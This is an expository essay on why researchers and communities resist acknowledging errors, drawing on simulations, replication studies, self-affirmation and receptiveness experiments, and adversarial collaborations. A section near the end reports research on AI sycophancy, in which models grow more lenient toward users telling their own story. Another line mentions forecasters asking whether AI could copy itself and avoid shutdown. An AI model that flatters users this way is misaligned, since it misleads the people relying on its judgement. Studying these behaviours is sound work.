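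Suppose the new way of teaching fractions works for either 60 or 40 percent of children. An enthusiast is 60 percent confident that it is the better method, and a sceptic is 30 percent confident. The enthusiast tries it on ten children and succeeds with seven, which raises her own confidence to 88 percent. If the sceptic trusted the report fully, she would rise to 68 percent. But let *m* be 2. The gap of 0.3 then gives *d* × *m* = 0.6, and the sceptic would have given this exact result a 9 percent chance. Her certainty that it occurred is therefore 1 − 0.6 × 0.91, or about 0.46. If she knew it had not occurred, she would be 26 percent confident in the method, so she ends up at:

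0.46 × 68% + 0.54 × 26% ≈ 45%

Both have moved towards the truth, yet the gap between them has grown from 30 points to 43. The sceptic will trust the enthusiast's next report even less, and if the gap reaches 50 points she will ignore the enthusiast. Because she is still below 50 percent, she also keeps using the old method, so she can't correct her belief through her own work.

Without distrust between agents, every simulated group eventually agreed. When O'Connor and Weatherall added distrust, 40 percent of groups agreed on the right answer, 10 percent agreed on the wrong one and 50 percent split permanently. They warn against taking these percentages too seriously, because the results depend on the simulation's settings. When distrust was too weak for anyone to ignore anyone else completely (*m* = 1), groups always agreed eventually but took two or three times as long.

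In the dispute over chronic Lyme disease, each side discounts the other's evidence because it distrusts the other side. Most physicians believe that a short course of antibiotics cures the infection and that lingering symptoms have other causes. They point to randomised trials in which longer treatment did not help. A minority believe that the infection can persist and that long treatment works. Both sides want patients to recover and can read the same studies, but the majority tend to regard the minority as quacks, and the minority suspect the majority of serving industry.

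This kind of distrust is different from defending one's own view. The sceptic in the example would doubt the enthusiast even if he reported a failure, which she would welcome. She would also fully accept a success from her own classroom or from someone who shared her opinion. A researcher protecting her reputation would be hardest on results that counted against her, whoever reported them. O'Connor and Weatherall stress that they can produce a lasting split without assuming any motivated reasoning. A split in a scientific community is therefore weak evidence that its members are defensive.

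Distrust can also be reasonable. In the 1950s, American tobacco companies set up a research committee that selectively shared misleading results about smoking. O'Connor and Weatherall describe another model, by Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner, in which one agent always produces biased results. Groups in this model did better when the other agents could learn to ignore that agent.

### Changing one's mind without telling anyone

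In the models so far, all the agents report their results honestly, and others can see which option each agent is testing. The models therefore leave out people who change their minds but have a motive to hide it.

In *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026) distinguish between researchers telling each other what they would expect to observe if a theory were true and telling each other how strongly they favour it. Their agents choose between two eighteenth-century theories of burning. According to one, a burning substance releases something called phlogiston and should get lighter, while according to the other, it takes in oxygen and should get heavier.

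In one simulation, sixteen agents compare the oxygen and phlogiston theories. A substance gets heavier, but only eight of the agents measure its weight. The other eight measure how much gas it takes up, which both theories predict equally well. All the agents share what they expect to observe under each theory. When they don't share which theory they favour, the agents who measure weight come to favour oxygen and those who measure gas come to favour phlogiston. When they also share how strongly they favour each theory, both groups come to favour oxygen.

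The tutoring researcher withholds similar information if she quietly drops her programme but keeps discussing tutoring in general. Sharing opinions helped in the simulation because the agents who had seen the decisive evidence had interpreted it correctly. If they had been confidently wrong, they would presumably have spread their mistake in the same way.

### Can argument correct individual bias?

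Simulated agents can only exchange results and opinions, whereas people can also give each other reasons, which the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber think makes a big difference. In *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), they propose that human reasoning evolved mainly to persuade other people and to judge their arguments. On this view, it is normal for people to look for reasons that support their own side. People who reason alone tend to become surer of what they already believe, but when people disagree, each makes the best case for one position and the others look for its faults.

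Their theory makes a prediction about how groups solve problems. A standard puzzle shows four cards, marked E, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they need to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on the other side. Many choose E and 4. The right answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 4 could.

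In 1998 the psychologists David Moshman and Molly Geil found that 9 percent of students solved a logic puzzle when working alone, but 75 percent of groups of five or six did. The discussion itself seems to have helped, although the study was small. If each student has a 9 percent chance of solving the puzzle alone, only about 43 percent of groups of six should contain anyone who could (1 − 0.91⁶), so the groups were not just copying a clever member.

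Another prediction is that people judge other people's arguments more strictly than their own. In 2016 Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues had people solve reasoning problems and explain their answers. Later, the researchers showed them one of their own explanations as if another participant had written it. Most people did not notice, and more than half of these people rejected the argument. They were more likely to reject it if it was bad.

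However, argument can correct a group only if somebody changes their mind. This is easy with the card puzzle, because people can see why 7 is right once someone explains it, and nobody's career depends on the 4. The tutoring researcher has more to lose, and her colleague can't prove his point as conclusively. If she never changes her mind, the seminar may produce excellent arguments on both sides without changing what anyone believes. Mercier and Sperber's theory also predicts little benefit when a group already agrees, since its members will mostly give each other more reasons for what they think.

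Conceding too quickly would cause a different problem. Nautilus' *Wikipedia and the Wisdom of Polarized Crowds* interviews a researcher who studied how politically mixed groups of editors write Wikipedia pages. More diverse groups had longer arguments, and editors of one page on a social issue grudgingly admitted that the result was stronger and more balanced. The researcher thinks that if they had changed their minds too easily, they would not have looked for the facts and counterarguments that improved the page. But Wikipedia's editors have to end up with a single text. They can let a correction stand without saying they were wrong, which is harder for someone whose study is disputed.

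The philosopher Uwe Peters similarly argues that values that push individual scientists towards a predetermined conclusion can make science as a whole more reliable, even when they worsen the individual's thinking. This is a reason to tolerate some stubbornness, but not necessarily to encourage it. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, note that a variety of approaches can also do harm by slowing agreement on a successful theory. They think science has better ways to maintain variety than stubbornness. For example, a funding agency can pay for work on several theories at once, and scientists can then weigh all the evidence fairly.

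### Do scientists change their minds?

In 2021 the psychologist Alexander McDiarmid and colleagues published a study that tracked what psychologists believed before and after four large replication projects. *Psychologists Substantially (But Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence* (McDiarmid, 2021), a dissertation on the same study, describes how 1,096 psychologists read summaries of up to three published findings and estimated how large each effect was and how likely it was to be more than trivially small. More than a year later, they read the replication results and estimated both again.

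The researchers used each person's first estimates to calculate how far Bayes' rule would have moved them if they had trusted the replication completely.

| Average confidence that the effect was more than trivial | Before | After | Bayesian model |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the replication should have lowered confidence | 63% | 28% | 5% |
| When the replication should have raised confidence | 68% | 80% | 97% |

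The psychologists clearly changed their minds, though by much less than the model implied. Some of their caution may have been justified, because a replication never tests exactly the same thing as the original study. But even those who gave a replication the best possible ratings for quality and similarity to the original changed their minds less than the model implied. When the replication should have lowered their confidence, they ended at 17 percent on average, while the model implied 4 percent.

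Defensiveness does not explain this shortfall well. People who badly wanted a finding to hold up lowered their confidence more than others after a bad result, partly because they had started higher. Among people who started with the same confidence, each step up a five-point scale of personal investment went with a final confidence only about 2 points higher. There was also no convincing evidence that people found more fault with a replication after learning that it contradicted them. Before seeing the results, people predicted how much various outcomes would change their minds, and they then changed them at least that much. Gordon and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Can scientists change their minds?*, conclude that personal investment did not undermine updating.

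The discounting model supports the same conclusion. If we treat the averages in the table as one person's opinions, which is only a rough approximation, the psychologists gave discouraging replications a weight (*w*) of about 0.43 and encouraging ones about 0.22, where 1 is full weight. We would expect people protecting their beliefs to discount discouraging results more than encouraging ones. It seems more likely that the psychologists were cautious about all new evidence, or reluctant to give answers as extreme as 5 or 97 percent.

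More intellectually humble people did update slightly more. People who considered themselves experts on confirmation bias and motivated reasoning did not.

The study does not show that scientists are immune to defensiveness. McDiarmid points out that many participants probably guessed what it was about and may have tried to look open-minded. They were also answering a private survey, and nearly all of them must have been judging other people's findings, whereas the researcher at the seminar has to respond in public to criticism of her own work.

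### After a leading scientist dies

The physicist Max Planck thought that a new scientific truth wins mainly because its opponents eventually die. Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin tested a version of this idea in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). They compared the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active in research with the fields of similar scientists who lived.

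After a scientist died, their former collaborators published less in the field. People who had never worked with the scientist published just over 8 percent more. Many of these newcomers came from outside the field and drew on different earlier research, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited.

This suggests that a leading scientist's presence had kept some good work out, but not that the scientist had refused to admit mistakes. Few of the 452 were editing journals or sitting on grant panels when they died, so most could not have blocked rivals directly. Outsiders may have expected a hostile reception, or may have thought there was little left to contribute while someone so good was working on the same problems. The researchers also found fewer newcomers where the dead scientist's collaborators still had influence over funding and journals. They counted papers rather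 than opinions, so the study can't show whether anyone's beliefs about a disputed claim changed.

If outsiders stay out of a field because they expect its leader to dismiss them, the leader may never have to refuse a criticism. There would then be no unanswered letters to count, and everyone in the field would seem to agree.

### Findings that survive in the literature

A community's published record can also lag behind its evidence. In 2021 Tom Hardwicke and colleagues looked at how researchers cited four psychological findings after large replications had strongly contradicted them. Favourable citations fell only slightly, according to APS Observer's *On the Right Side of Being Wrong*. The same year, Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy compared citations of studies in psychology, economics and general science that other researchers had tried to replicate. The studies that failed to replicate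 were cited the most, and only 12 percent of the papers citing them acknowledged the failure.

These results seem to conflict with McDiarmid's, since his psychologists' confidence fell from 63 to 28 percent after discouraging replications. But he showed them the replications. Other researchers who cite an old finding may never have heard that it failed to replicate, and may have copied the reference from another paper. McDiarmid notes that science can correct itself this way only if researchers run replications, others read them, and those readers change their minds. His study tested only the last step, and the citation studies don't show which step failed.

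Authors may have other reasons to keep citing a contradicted study. They may want to credit it for a method, or think that the replication was flawed. Surprising findings may also attract more citations because they are interesting, and be less likely to replicate. In that case, studies that failed to replicate would be cited more even if nobody was defending them.

Researchers may also misread mixed results without having any stake in them. Van den Akker, Wicherts and colleagues (2023), in *How do psychology researchers interpret the results of multiple replication studies?*, showed psychologists the results of four experiments on the same theory. The psychologists believed the theory more when more of the results were statistically significant. Many seemed to just count the significant results, and hardly any combined the evidence as Bayes' rule requires. Counting can badly mislead researchers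 because a small study may miss a real effect, so four experiments with one significant result can be better evidence for a theory than they look.

*Free Information Disrupts Even Bayesian Crowds* (2026) reports simulations in which agents who reason perfectly pass on individual pieces of evidence. Groups made worse decisions when agents could exchange a lot of evidence but did so mainly with like-minded peers.

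Hardwicke and colleagues accept that a failed replication does not necessarily discredit the original finding, and that researchers have challenged some of the replications covered by their study. But they ask authors who cite such a finding favourably to cite the replication too and discuss why the results differ. An author could do this without conceding anything, and readers would at least learn that there is a dispute.

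## What makes people less defensive in a conversation

The tutoring researcher's colleague can choose how to bring up the waiting list when he next sees her, even though he can't change how a whole field cites failed studies. Psychologists have tested ways to prepare people for criticism and ways to word it, and writers on argument offer advice for when the other person might back down.

A method that makes someone less defensive may still do less than a critic hopes. The researcher might sound friendlier but examine the waiting list no more fairly, or she might examine it fairly and still not change her mind.

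### Writing about a cherished value first

In self-affirmation exercises, people write about something they value, which is meant to make them feel less threatened. In *Using self-affirmation to increase intellectual humility in debate*, Paul Hanel and colleagues tested one such exercise with 303 people, mostly students. They randomly assigned each discussion group to one of two writing tasks. In some groups, people ranked their most important values and wrote about why the top one mattered to them and how it guided their behaviour. In the others, people wrote about why they liked or disliked five drinks, such as tea and milk.

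Everyone then saw eight arguments for keeping English tuition fees at £9,250 a year. People in an earlier survey had judged four of them strong and four weak. Participants rated how persuasive each argument was, then spent 15 minutes in small groups trying to agree on the strongest and the weakest. One member of each group secretly worked for the researchers and resisted whatever the others were settling on.

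The researchers recorded 116 discussions. Linguists who didn't know which task people had done counted certain kinds of remark, and the researchers combined the counts into a score for each person:

humility = qualified engagement − boosted conviction − servility

Qualified engagement is the number of times a speaker responded to others with more than a bare yes, for example "yeah, that's right" or "okay, but". Boosted conviction is the number of expressions such as "obviously" and "always". Servility is the number of bare responses such as "yeah", divided by one plus the other two counts.

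Someone who makes six remarks of the first kind, says "obviously" four times and gives six bare yeses scores 6 − 4 − 6/11, or about 1.5. Someone who only says "yeah" twelve times scores −12, and so does someone who only says "obviously" twelve times. Under the formula, a yes-man therefore scores as no humbler than a bully, which fits the philosophy of Alessandra Tanesini, who worked on the study.

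The exercise had a small effect. People who had written about a value scored −1.61 on average and the others −3.82, a difference of 0.27 standard deviations. About 61 percent of the first group scored above the second group's average, compared with an expected 50 percent if the exercise did nothing. The result is only just statistically significant after adjusting for people in the same discussion influencing each other (p = 0.048 or 0.039, depending on the model).

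The writing task made no detectable difference to how people rated the arguments. They rated strong arguments slightly higher than weak ones, at 3.78 against 3.51 on a seven-point scale. Hanel and colleagues suggest that having to discuss the arguments made everyone examine them closely, so the writing task could add little. But participants rated the arguments before the discussion, so this explanation works only if they were already preparing for it.

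It is also unclear why the exercise changed how people spoke. One theory is that affirmation makes people feel more warmly towards others. Those who wrote about a value reported more empathy, sympathy and gratitude, but they also felt sadder, more scared and less content. None of these feelings was associated with a higher humility score. The standard explanation is that affirmation makes people feel more secure in their own worth, but the researchers didn't measure this, so they couldn't test it.

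People's answers on the Comprehensive Intellectual Humility Scale didn't predict their scores either. But the scores measure only how people talk, so a participant could score high without changing her mind about anything.

### Earlier successes and later failures

Some earlier experiments had also found effects on opinions. Cohen, Aronson and Steele (2000), in *When Beliefs Yield to Evidence*, gave 72 students with strong views on the death penalty a report that attacked those views. Beforehand, some students wrote about a trait they valued in themselves, such as a sense of humour, while others listed everything they had eaten and drunk in the past two days. Those who wrote about the trait responded more favourably to the report and its supposed authors. But their attitudes to the death penalty moved towards the report's position by 1.74 points on a 13-point scale, hardly more than the others'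 1.56.

The researchers then tried a stronger boost on 80 other students, telling some of them that they had scored in the top 5 percent on a test of reading other people. Of the students told this, 62 percent moved at least two points towards the report on a seven-point scale, compared with 40 percent of students who had heard nothing about their results.

In a third experiment, 64 students read a debate about abortion and then did a writing exercise. Students who wrote about their most important value favoured their own side's debater by 1.00 point on a nine-point scale, compared with 1.74 points for the others, mainly because they rated their own side's debater lower. Both groups said the debate had made them more confident in their views, but those who wrote about their most important value reported a smaller increase.

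These students became easier to persuade, but that doesn't show they became more accurate, because Cohen and colleagues had invented the death penalty reports and given supporters and opponents opposite findings. A better test is whether affirmation helps people tell good arguments from bad ones. Correll (2000), in *Motivated Resistance to Counterattitudinal Arguments*, tested this on students using arguments about a rise in tuition fees. Students who had not done an affirmation exercise rejected strong opposing arguments and did not distinguish them from weak ones. Those who had rated the strong opposing arguments more positively. However, affirmation reduced bias only among students who considered the issue important.

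Hanel and colleagues did not find that result, though it is the one people would most like to see in the seminar.

Later work on politics has been discouraging. In *Self-Affirmation and Identity-Driven Political Behavior*, Lyons, Farhart and colleagues brought together 11 experiments by eight research teams, including previously unpublished results. The teams looked for effects of self-affirmation on outcomes including conspiracy beliefs, beliefs about climate change and dislike of the other party. The largest experiment had about 3,800 people.

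Affirmation made no detectable difference overall. The theory predicts that it mainly helps people who feel threatened, such as strong partisans, so the researchers also checked whether it affected those people more. Of 23 estimates, only one clearly differed from zero, about what chance would produce. The combined estimate was −0.019 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.120 to 0.083. That interval includes modest effects, and the researchers warn against relying on an average of such different outcomes.

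They also point out that the earlier political studies were small. The three experiments by Cohen et al. (2007) had 43, 35 and 39 students. One of them counted the concessions that pro-choice students made over abortion, a measure unusually close to the behaviour that matters here. But its comparison group had written about a time they failed to live up to an important value. If that made them more defensive, affirmation could appear to reduce defensiveness even though it had no effect.

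Affirmation may sometimes do harm. *Affirmed yet unaware* (Sherman et al., 2009) mentions studies in which affirmation made people less open-minded in a negotiation or led them to process information more shallowly.

The null results don't settle what would happen in a seminar. Five of the 11 experiments gave people no new information to resist, and all of them were about politics rather than a person's own work. The tutoring researcher could still try the exercise, since it takes only ten minutes. It might make her sound slightly more open, but there isn't good evidence that it would make her more likely to concede.

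### How the critic words the objection

The colleague has more control over his own words. In *Conversational receptiveness*, Yeomans, Minson and colleagues studied the language people use to show they are willing to engage with an opposing view. They trained a computer program to recognise wording that people perceive as receptive. The table gives the weights from a later version of the program. Wording with a positive weight makes a text seem more receptive.

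| Feature | Examples | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on something | "I agree", "you are right" | +0.263 |
| Showing understanding | "I understand" | +0.255 |
| Presenting a view as one's own | "I think", "in my opinion" | +0.047 |
| Hedging | "sometimes", "maybe" | +0.037 |
| Positive emotion | "great" | +0.029 |
| Reasoning words | "because", "therefore" | −0.004 |
| Negative emotion | "terrible" | −0.006 |
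| Stating disagreement | "I don't agree" | −0.023 |
| Belittling adverbs | "just", "only", "simply" | −0.053 |
| Negation | "did not", "never" | −0.071 |

The researchers call the second feature acknowledgement, but a speaker can show that she understands a criticism without granting that it has any force.

Julia Minson teaches the main features under the acronym H.E.A.R.: hedge your claims, emphasise agreement, acknowledge the other perspective and reframe to the positive. Minson (2026), in *Ways to keep talking — and maybe find way forward — amid riven times*, thinks that acknowledgement often goes wrong because people claim to have listened without proving it. Her example is "I hear you, but we just don't have the budget." In a better reply, the speaker first describes the other person's worry, here that cheap cabinet fittings will spoil the look of a new building, and still refuses to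 pay for better ones.

The colleague might object by saying, "You can't say the programme works. The children on the waiting list improved just as much, so your figures prove nothing." A more receptive version would be, "I agree that the children you tutored are better at maths than they were a year ago, and I understand why their teachers are pleased. I think they might have improved anyway, because the children on the waiting list did about as well. It would be great to see the two groups side by side."

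The second version opens with something true that both of them believe, and it drops "can't", "just" and "nothing". It uses "because". Minson advises against reasoning words because they can sound condescending, but their weight in the table is close to zero, and an objection without its reason would be much less useful to the researcher.

"Might have improved anyway" also claims a little less than "prove nothing". This is better if the colleague is unsure, as he should be when the waiting list is short. If he were nearly certain, the hedge would mislead the head teacher about how serious the problem was. Minson responds to worries about hedging by saying that most issues are complex and that a speaker who leaves no room for doubt seems less thoughtful. This is a good answer for many political disputes, but a weaker one for an arithmetical error.

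### Whether receptive wording spreads

In one study by Yeomans and colleagues, government executives discussed policies they disagreed on. The executives whom their partners and the program rated as more receptive also struck their partners as better teammates and advisers. The executives' ratings of their own receptiveness did not predict these judgments, so people may not be good judges of how they come across.

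A courteous speaker might seem weak and invite the other person to push harder. *Conversational receptiveness transmits between parties* tests this possibility in several studies, one of which reexamined the executives' conversations.

In that project, 119 pairs exchanged written messages over five rounds. Partners' receptiveness was unrelated at the start but became similar over time. Nearly all of the change came from the initially less receptive partner becoming more receptive.

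They then ran an experiment in which 729 American liberals and conservatives each wrote a reply to an opponent. They taught some of the writers to use receptive wording and offered them a chance to win $50 for the most receptive messages. The rest replied however they liked. Another 2,328 people each read and answered one of these replies from the other side.

The training made writers' messages 1.44 standard deviations more receptive than those of untrained writers. People who replied to a trained writer were also more receptive, by 0.31 standard deviations, without any training themselves. They did more than copy phrases, since a writer's hedge, for example, could make the reader more likely to express agreement. A single receptive message also improved readers' opinions of the writer and of the writer's political side.

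All of this concerns tone and goodwill. A reader who answers "I understand your point, though I think we need stricter rules" counts as more receptive whether or not she has given the point any weight. The tutoring researcher could learn the same technique, say how much she appreciates the question about the waiting list, and then talk about something else, which would be polite but still logically rude.

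Receptive wording may keep a discussion going long enough for an argument to have an effect. Yeomans and colleagues found that discussions between Wikipedia editors were less likely to end in a personal attack if they began with receptive wording. This correlation may partly reflect calmer topics or calmer editors.

Listening well might help in a similar way. Itzchakov and colleagues, among others, have found that people think better of an opponent who seems to listen well. Experiments that use actors or trained social workers as listeners consistently show benefits, but it is hard to tell whether these come from the nodding, the eye contact, the small encouraging noises or something else, so a critic can't be sure which to practise.

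### Leaving the other person a way out

Even a courteous objection can leave the researcher no way to accept it without losing face. The blogger Scott Alexander discusses this problem in *How to Not Lose an Argument* (2009). He thinks that many clever people are good at winning arguments by looking cleverer than the other person but bad at winning them by changing the other person's mind.

He imagines an atheist who asks a believer called Theo how a grown man can believe in talking snakes, and then blames him for the Crusades. Theo can now conclude either that God exists, or that he himself is an idiot who shares the blame for millions of deaths and must give up some status to a person he already dislikes. Most people in his position would decide that God exists, and defend the idea harder than before. The insults have made a mistake harder to admit without adding any evidence that he made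 one.

Yudkowsky argues that if someone thinks morality is impossible without God, another argument against God will only frighten him. It is better to show him first that morality could survive without God, so that he can look at the evidence with less to lose. Alexander adds that people also need a way to back down in front of others. He once dreamed that God had come down to Earth, and his first thought was that he could never face the religious friends he had argued with.

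Alexander's remedy is to be nice and to stop sounding like a typical opponent. He once told a Christian friend that he found the atheist writer Christopher Hitchens irritating, and another time that he loved religious music. The friend responded by praising scientific theories. Alexander did not convert him, but thinks the friend left with a better understanding of atheism. He warns against faking this, and advises critics to learn to appreciate the other view while still thinking it wrong if the evidence is against it.

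The colleague could apply this by separating the mistake from the researcher's competence. If he left out the same comparison in his first evaluation, he might tell her so. She could then accept the point about the waiting list without accepting that she is a bad researcher.

A reader of *Logical Rudeness* raised the main objection, that people who never feel defeated drift back to their old beliefs. Another reader suspected that such people had never really understood the argument and had only seemed to agree. The first reader later settled on a middle view, that people can drift away from some beliefs but have to make a clean break with others. A reader who favoured sparing people's dignity said he had once or twice heard someone earnestly argue for the position he had urged on them two months before.

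Alexander also relied on personal experience, so his evidence is no better than theirs. But someone can be given a way out and still acknowledge the change aloud. The colleague could say, "So the next write-up should include the waiting-list scores," and the researcher could agree without saying she had been wrong. The head teacher would hear that something had changed, and the researcher would have made a small public commitment that might stop her from drifting back.

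### Criticism from a chatbot

The researcher could also ask an AI system to criticise her study in private, where she could agree without losing face. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments suggesting that AI conversation partners that combine receptive language with active listening can make people more intellectually humble and more willing to engage with opponents.

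An AI system can also keep people comfortable by giving in to them, which researchers call sycophancy. People tend to like this. Isley and colleagues cite earlier work by Myra Cheng and colleagues, in which people rated advice higher when it blamed them less. Cheng and colleagues also reported that sycophantic AI reduced people's prosocial intentions and made them more dependent on it.

To separate courtesy from flattery, Isley and colleagues compared replies that gave the same verdict and differed only in wording. They took posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Each of 200 participants read five posts, each with two replies that told the poster they were wrong. One was the original reply, by a human or an AI model, and the other was a more receptive version written by a model.

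| Average | Human original | AI original |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in quality from the rewrite (seven-point scale) | +1.50 | +0.13 |
| Which reply the person would listen to (−2 original, +2 rewrite) | +1.00 | +0.24 |
| Whom participants would ask for advice (−2 original, +2 rewrite) | +0.99 | +0.20 |

Participants who agreed that the person was in the wrong also preferred the receptive versions, so they weren't just siding with the person. The gains were probably smaller for AI replies because these were more receptive to begin with, so courtesy seems to help most when the original is blunt.

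However, the participants were guessing how somebody else would react. Nobody had told them they were in the wrong, and the experiment did not measure whether anyone listened, conceded or changed their behaviour. The rewrites may also have been more fluent.

The researchers then checked whether a model that tries to be receptive is more lenient toward the person it is talking to. They gave models each conflict twice, once as the user told it and once in a neutral description. A score of 0.5 means the user's telling made no difference on average, and a higher score means the model blamed users less when they told the story themselves.

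When the researchers asked only for more receptive replies, Claude Sonnet 5's leniency score rose from 0.47 to 0.56 and Gemini 3.7 Flash's from 0.49 to 0.54. At 0.56, the share of cases in which a model is more lenient towards the user's own telling is 12 percentage points larger than the share in which it is harsher. The researchers got a better result when each model reached its judgement first and reworded it afterwards. Both models became much more receptive, but their scores were only 0.48 and 0.50. The colleague could likewise write down exactly what is wrong with the comparison before he thinks about how to say it kindly.

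## Rules and procedures communities use to get errors acknowledged

The tutoring researcher's colleague may get no answer even if he words his objection perfectly. Seminars, journals and online forums can adopt rules that make an answer more likely, regardless of how the two of them feel.

### Agreeing on a test beforehand

In an adversarial collaboration, an idea of the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, people who disagree design a study together. Before anyone sees the results, they write down what each side predicts and which results would count against it. This makes excuses harder to find afterwards, because both sides have already approved the test.

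The researcher and her colleague could agree to allocate 100 tutoring places among 200 families by lottery and have an outsider mark the maths tests. She might predict that tutored children will score at least five points higher than the others, and he might predict a gap of less than two. They would also have to agree on what to conclude from a gap of three. She could still object that the test was too short or the sample too small, but she would have to do so before she saw the results.

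This takes time, money and two willing opponents, and they need a question that a study can answer.

### Two theories of consciousness

The best-known recent example is *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025). According to global workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, plays a large part. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how far a network can influence itself, and its supporters expect the most important network to be towards the back of the brain.

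Leaders of both camps helped write the predictions and co-authored the published plan (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023). Researchers who favoured neither theory then collected and analysed the data. They showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, and recorded their brain activity with scanners, magnetic sensors or, in patients with epilepsy, implanted electrodes.

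| Question | Integrated information theory | Global workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the brain carry information about what a person sees? | Mostly at the back. The results agreed. | In the prefrontal cortex too. The results agreed for broad categories, such as face or object, but mostly not for which way a face was turned. |
| What happens while a picture stays on the screen? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the picture. The results agreed for categories but not for orientation. | The prefrontal cortex responds when the picture appears and again when it disappears. Only the first response showed up. |
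| Which areas synchronise? | Areas at the back, for as long as the picture lasts. The researchers did not find this. | The prefrontal cortex and areas that recognise the picture, briefly. The planned measure did not show this, but another one did. |

Equipment problems are unlikely to explain why the second response predicted by workspace theory was missing. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes recorded the predicted pattern, but the same analysis found it at ten electrodes elsewhere in the brain. The absence of the synchrony predicted by integrated information theory is weaker evidence against that theory, because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas that mattered most for the prediction.

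Supporters of integrated information theory acknowledged that the results did not confirm their prediction about synchrony. They suggested that the study had too few electrodes, that the synchrony might occur at lower frequencies than they had predicted, and that the analysts had selected electrodes more loosely than planned. They took the other results as support for their theory. *GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace’*, a reply from supporters of the rival theory, stresses the predictions that were confirmed, such as the response when a picture appears.

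Neither camp gave up its theory. According to Monash Lens' *How does consciousness work?*, Kahneman had told the team to expect this because scientists cling to their theories even when the evidence goes against them. Ferrante and colleagues had also foreseen that theorists could keep the mathematical core of a theory while changing their minds about where in the brain to look. They gave no overall verdict and invited readers to weigh the evidence themselves.

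The procedure therefore produced some acknowledgement but little concession. But readers can compare each explanation with what its supporters said beforehand, which the tutoring seminar never allowed. They can see that the suggestion about lower frequencies is a new claim that needs its own test. Some of the theorists have joined a follow-up study in monkeys and mice, and Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) have published the plan for it. Supporters of integrated information theory hope that denser recordings in animals will settle the question of synchrony.

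Such an agreement binds only the people who made it. Zimmer (2025) reports in the New York Times that the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau, who has his own theory, thought the team had not specified carefully enough where in the brain it would test each prediction. Lau then helped write an open letter, signed by 124 experts, that criticised the experiment and called integrated information theory pseudoscience.

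Christof Koch, one of that theory's leading supporters, did concede a bet in 2023. He had bet the philosopher David Chalmers in 1998 that researchers would find a clear signature of consciousness in the brain within 25 years. Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* describes the experiment's results as supporting his concession. Because the bet had a deadline, he couldn't say, as some of Tetlock's experts did, that the event would still happen but later.

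### Forecasters who disagree about AI

Opponents can use a similar method when no experiment could settle their dispute for decades. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Josh Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute describe an eight-week project with 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 (roughly, extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers). Half were experts in the field who were worried, and the rest were sceptics, mostly "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events.

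The worried group's median estimate fell from 25 percent to 20 percent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1 percent to 0.12 percent. Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that neither group had moved substantially towards the other.

Participants were also asked to look for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, participants expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap by only about 1 point.

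Eight weeks is far longer than a seminar, so the groups can't have disagreed just because they hadn't heard each other's reasons. They were also closer on the broader question of whether AI would do severe harm to humanity, such as a large fall in population or wellbeing, within the next thousand years. The sceptics put the chance at 30 percent and the worried group at 40 percent. Much of the dispute therefore seems to be about how soon and how completely things could go wrong.

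In 2025 the institute checked some forecasts from an earlier tournament that had revealed the same disagreement. In 2022 superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts had given 8.6 percent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025, so both groups had underestimated the pace of progress, the superforecasters by more. This counts against the sceptics' view of AI progress, but it is much weaker evidence about catastrophe. The deadline for the question about self-copying is 2030.

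### Inviting authors to report their doubts

Researchers who lose confidence in their own findings need somewhere to say so. Journals mostly offer corrections and retractions, which suit definite errors better than doubts. Rohrer and colleagues' Loss-of-Confidence Project instead asked psychologists for short statements. Researchers could contribute if they no longer trusted the main result of one of their studies, mainly because of a flaw in its design or analysis, and took responsibility for that flaw. Contributors gained a publication as co-authors of the resulting article.

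A statement of doubt requires less certainty than a retraction, so it suits scientists who keep quiet because they don't feel sure enough. That was the most common reason for keeping quiet in the project's survey. The tutoring researcher, for example, wouldn't need to work out whether her programme has any effect before reporting that she had left out the waiting list.

Few people took up the offer. The project published only 13 statements, although more than a hundred of the scientists in its survey had lost confidence in a finding. Nobody compared the project with a field that had no such scheme, so we can't tell from it how much an invitation increases disclosure. But some researchers will disclose things that no reader could have discovered, as Stefan Schmukle did with his three unreported correlations.

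### A symbol for a changed mind

On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, people post an opinion they hold and have to stay for the first few hours to answer challenges. If a comment changes their view, even slightly, they reply with a delta (∆), the mathematical symbol for change, and explain what changed. A program then adds one to a score beside the challenger's name. Other readers can award deltas too.

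The rule gives people a routine way to acknowledge a point without announcing defeat, and it shows everyone else which argument worked. But the score goes to the persuader, and the person who changed their mind gets only the approval of an audience that came to see that happen.

Chenhao Tan and colleagues studied more than two years of these discussions in *Winning Arguments* (2016). Challengers did better if they joined early. They also did better if they used different words from the original post, perhaps because they were raising new considerations. A little back-and-forth with the poster was associated with more success, but long exchanges rarely ended in a delta. These are correlations, so a long exchange may just be a sign that the poster was never going to change their view.

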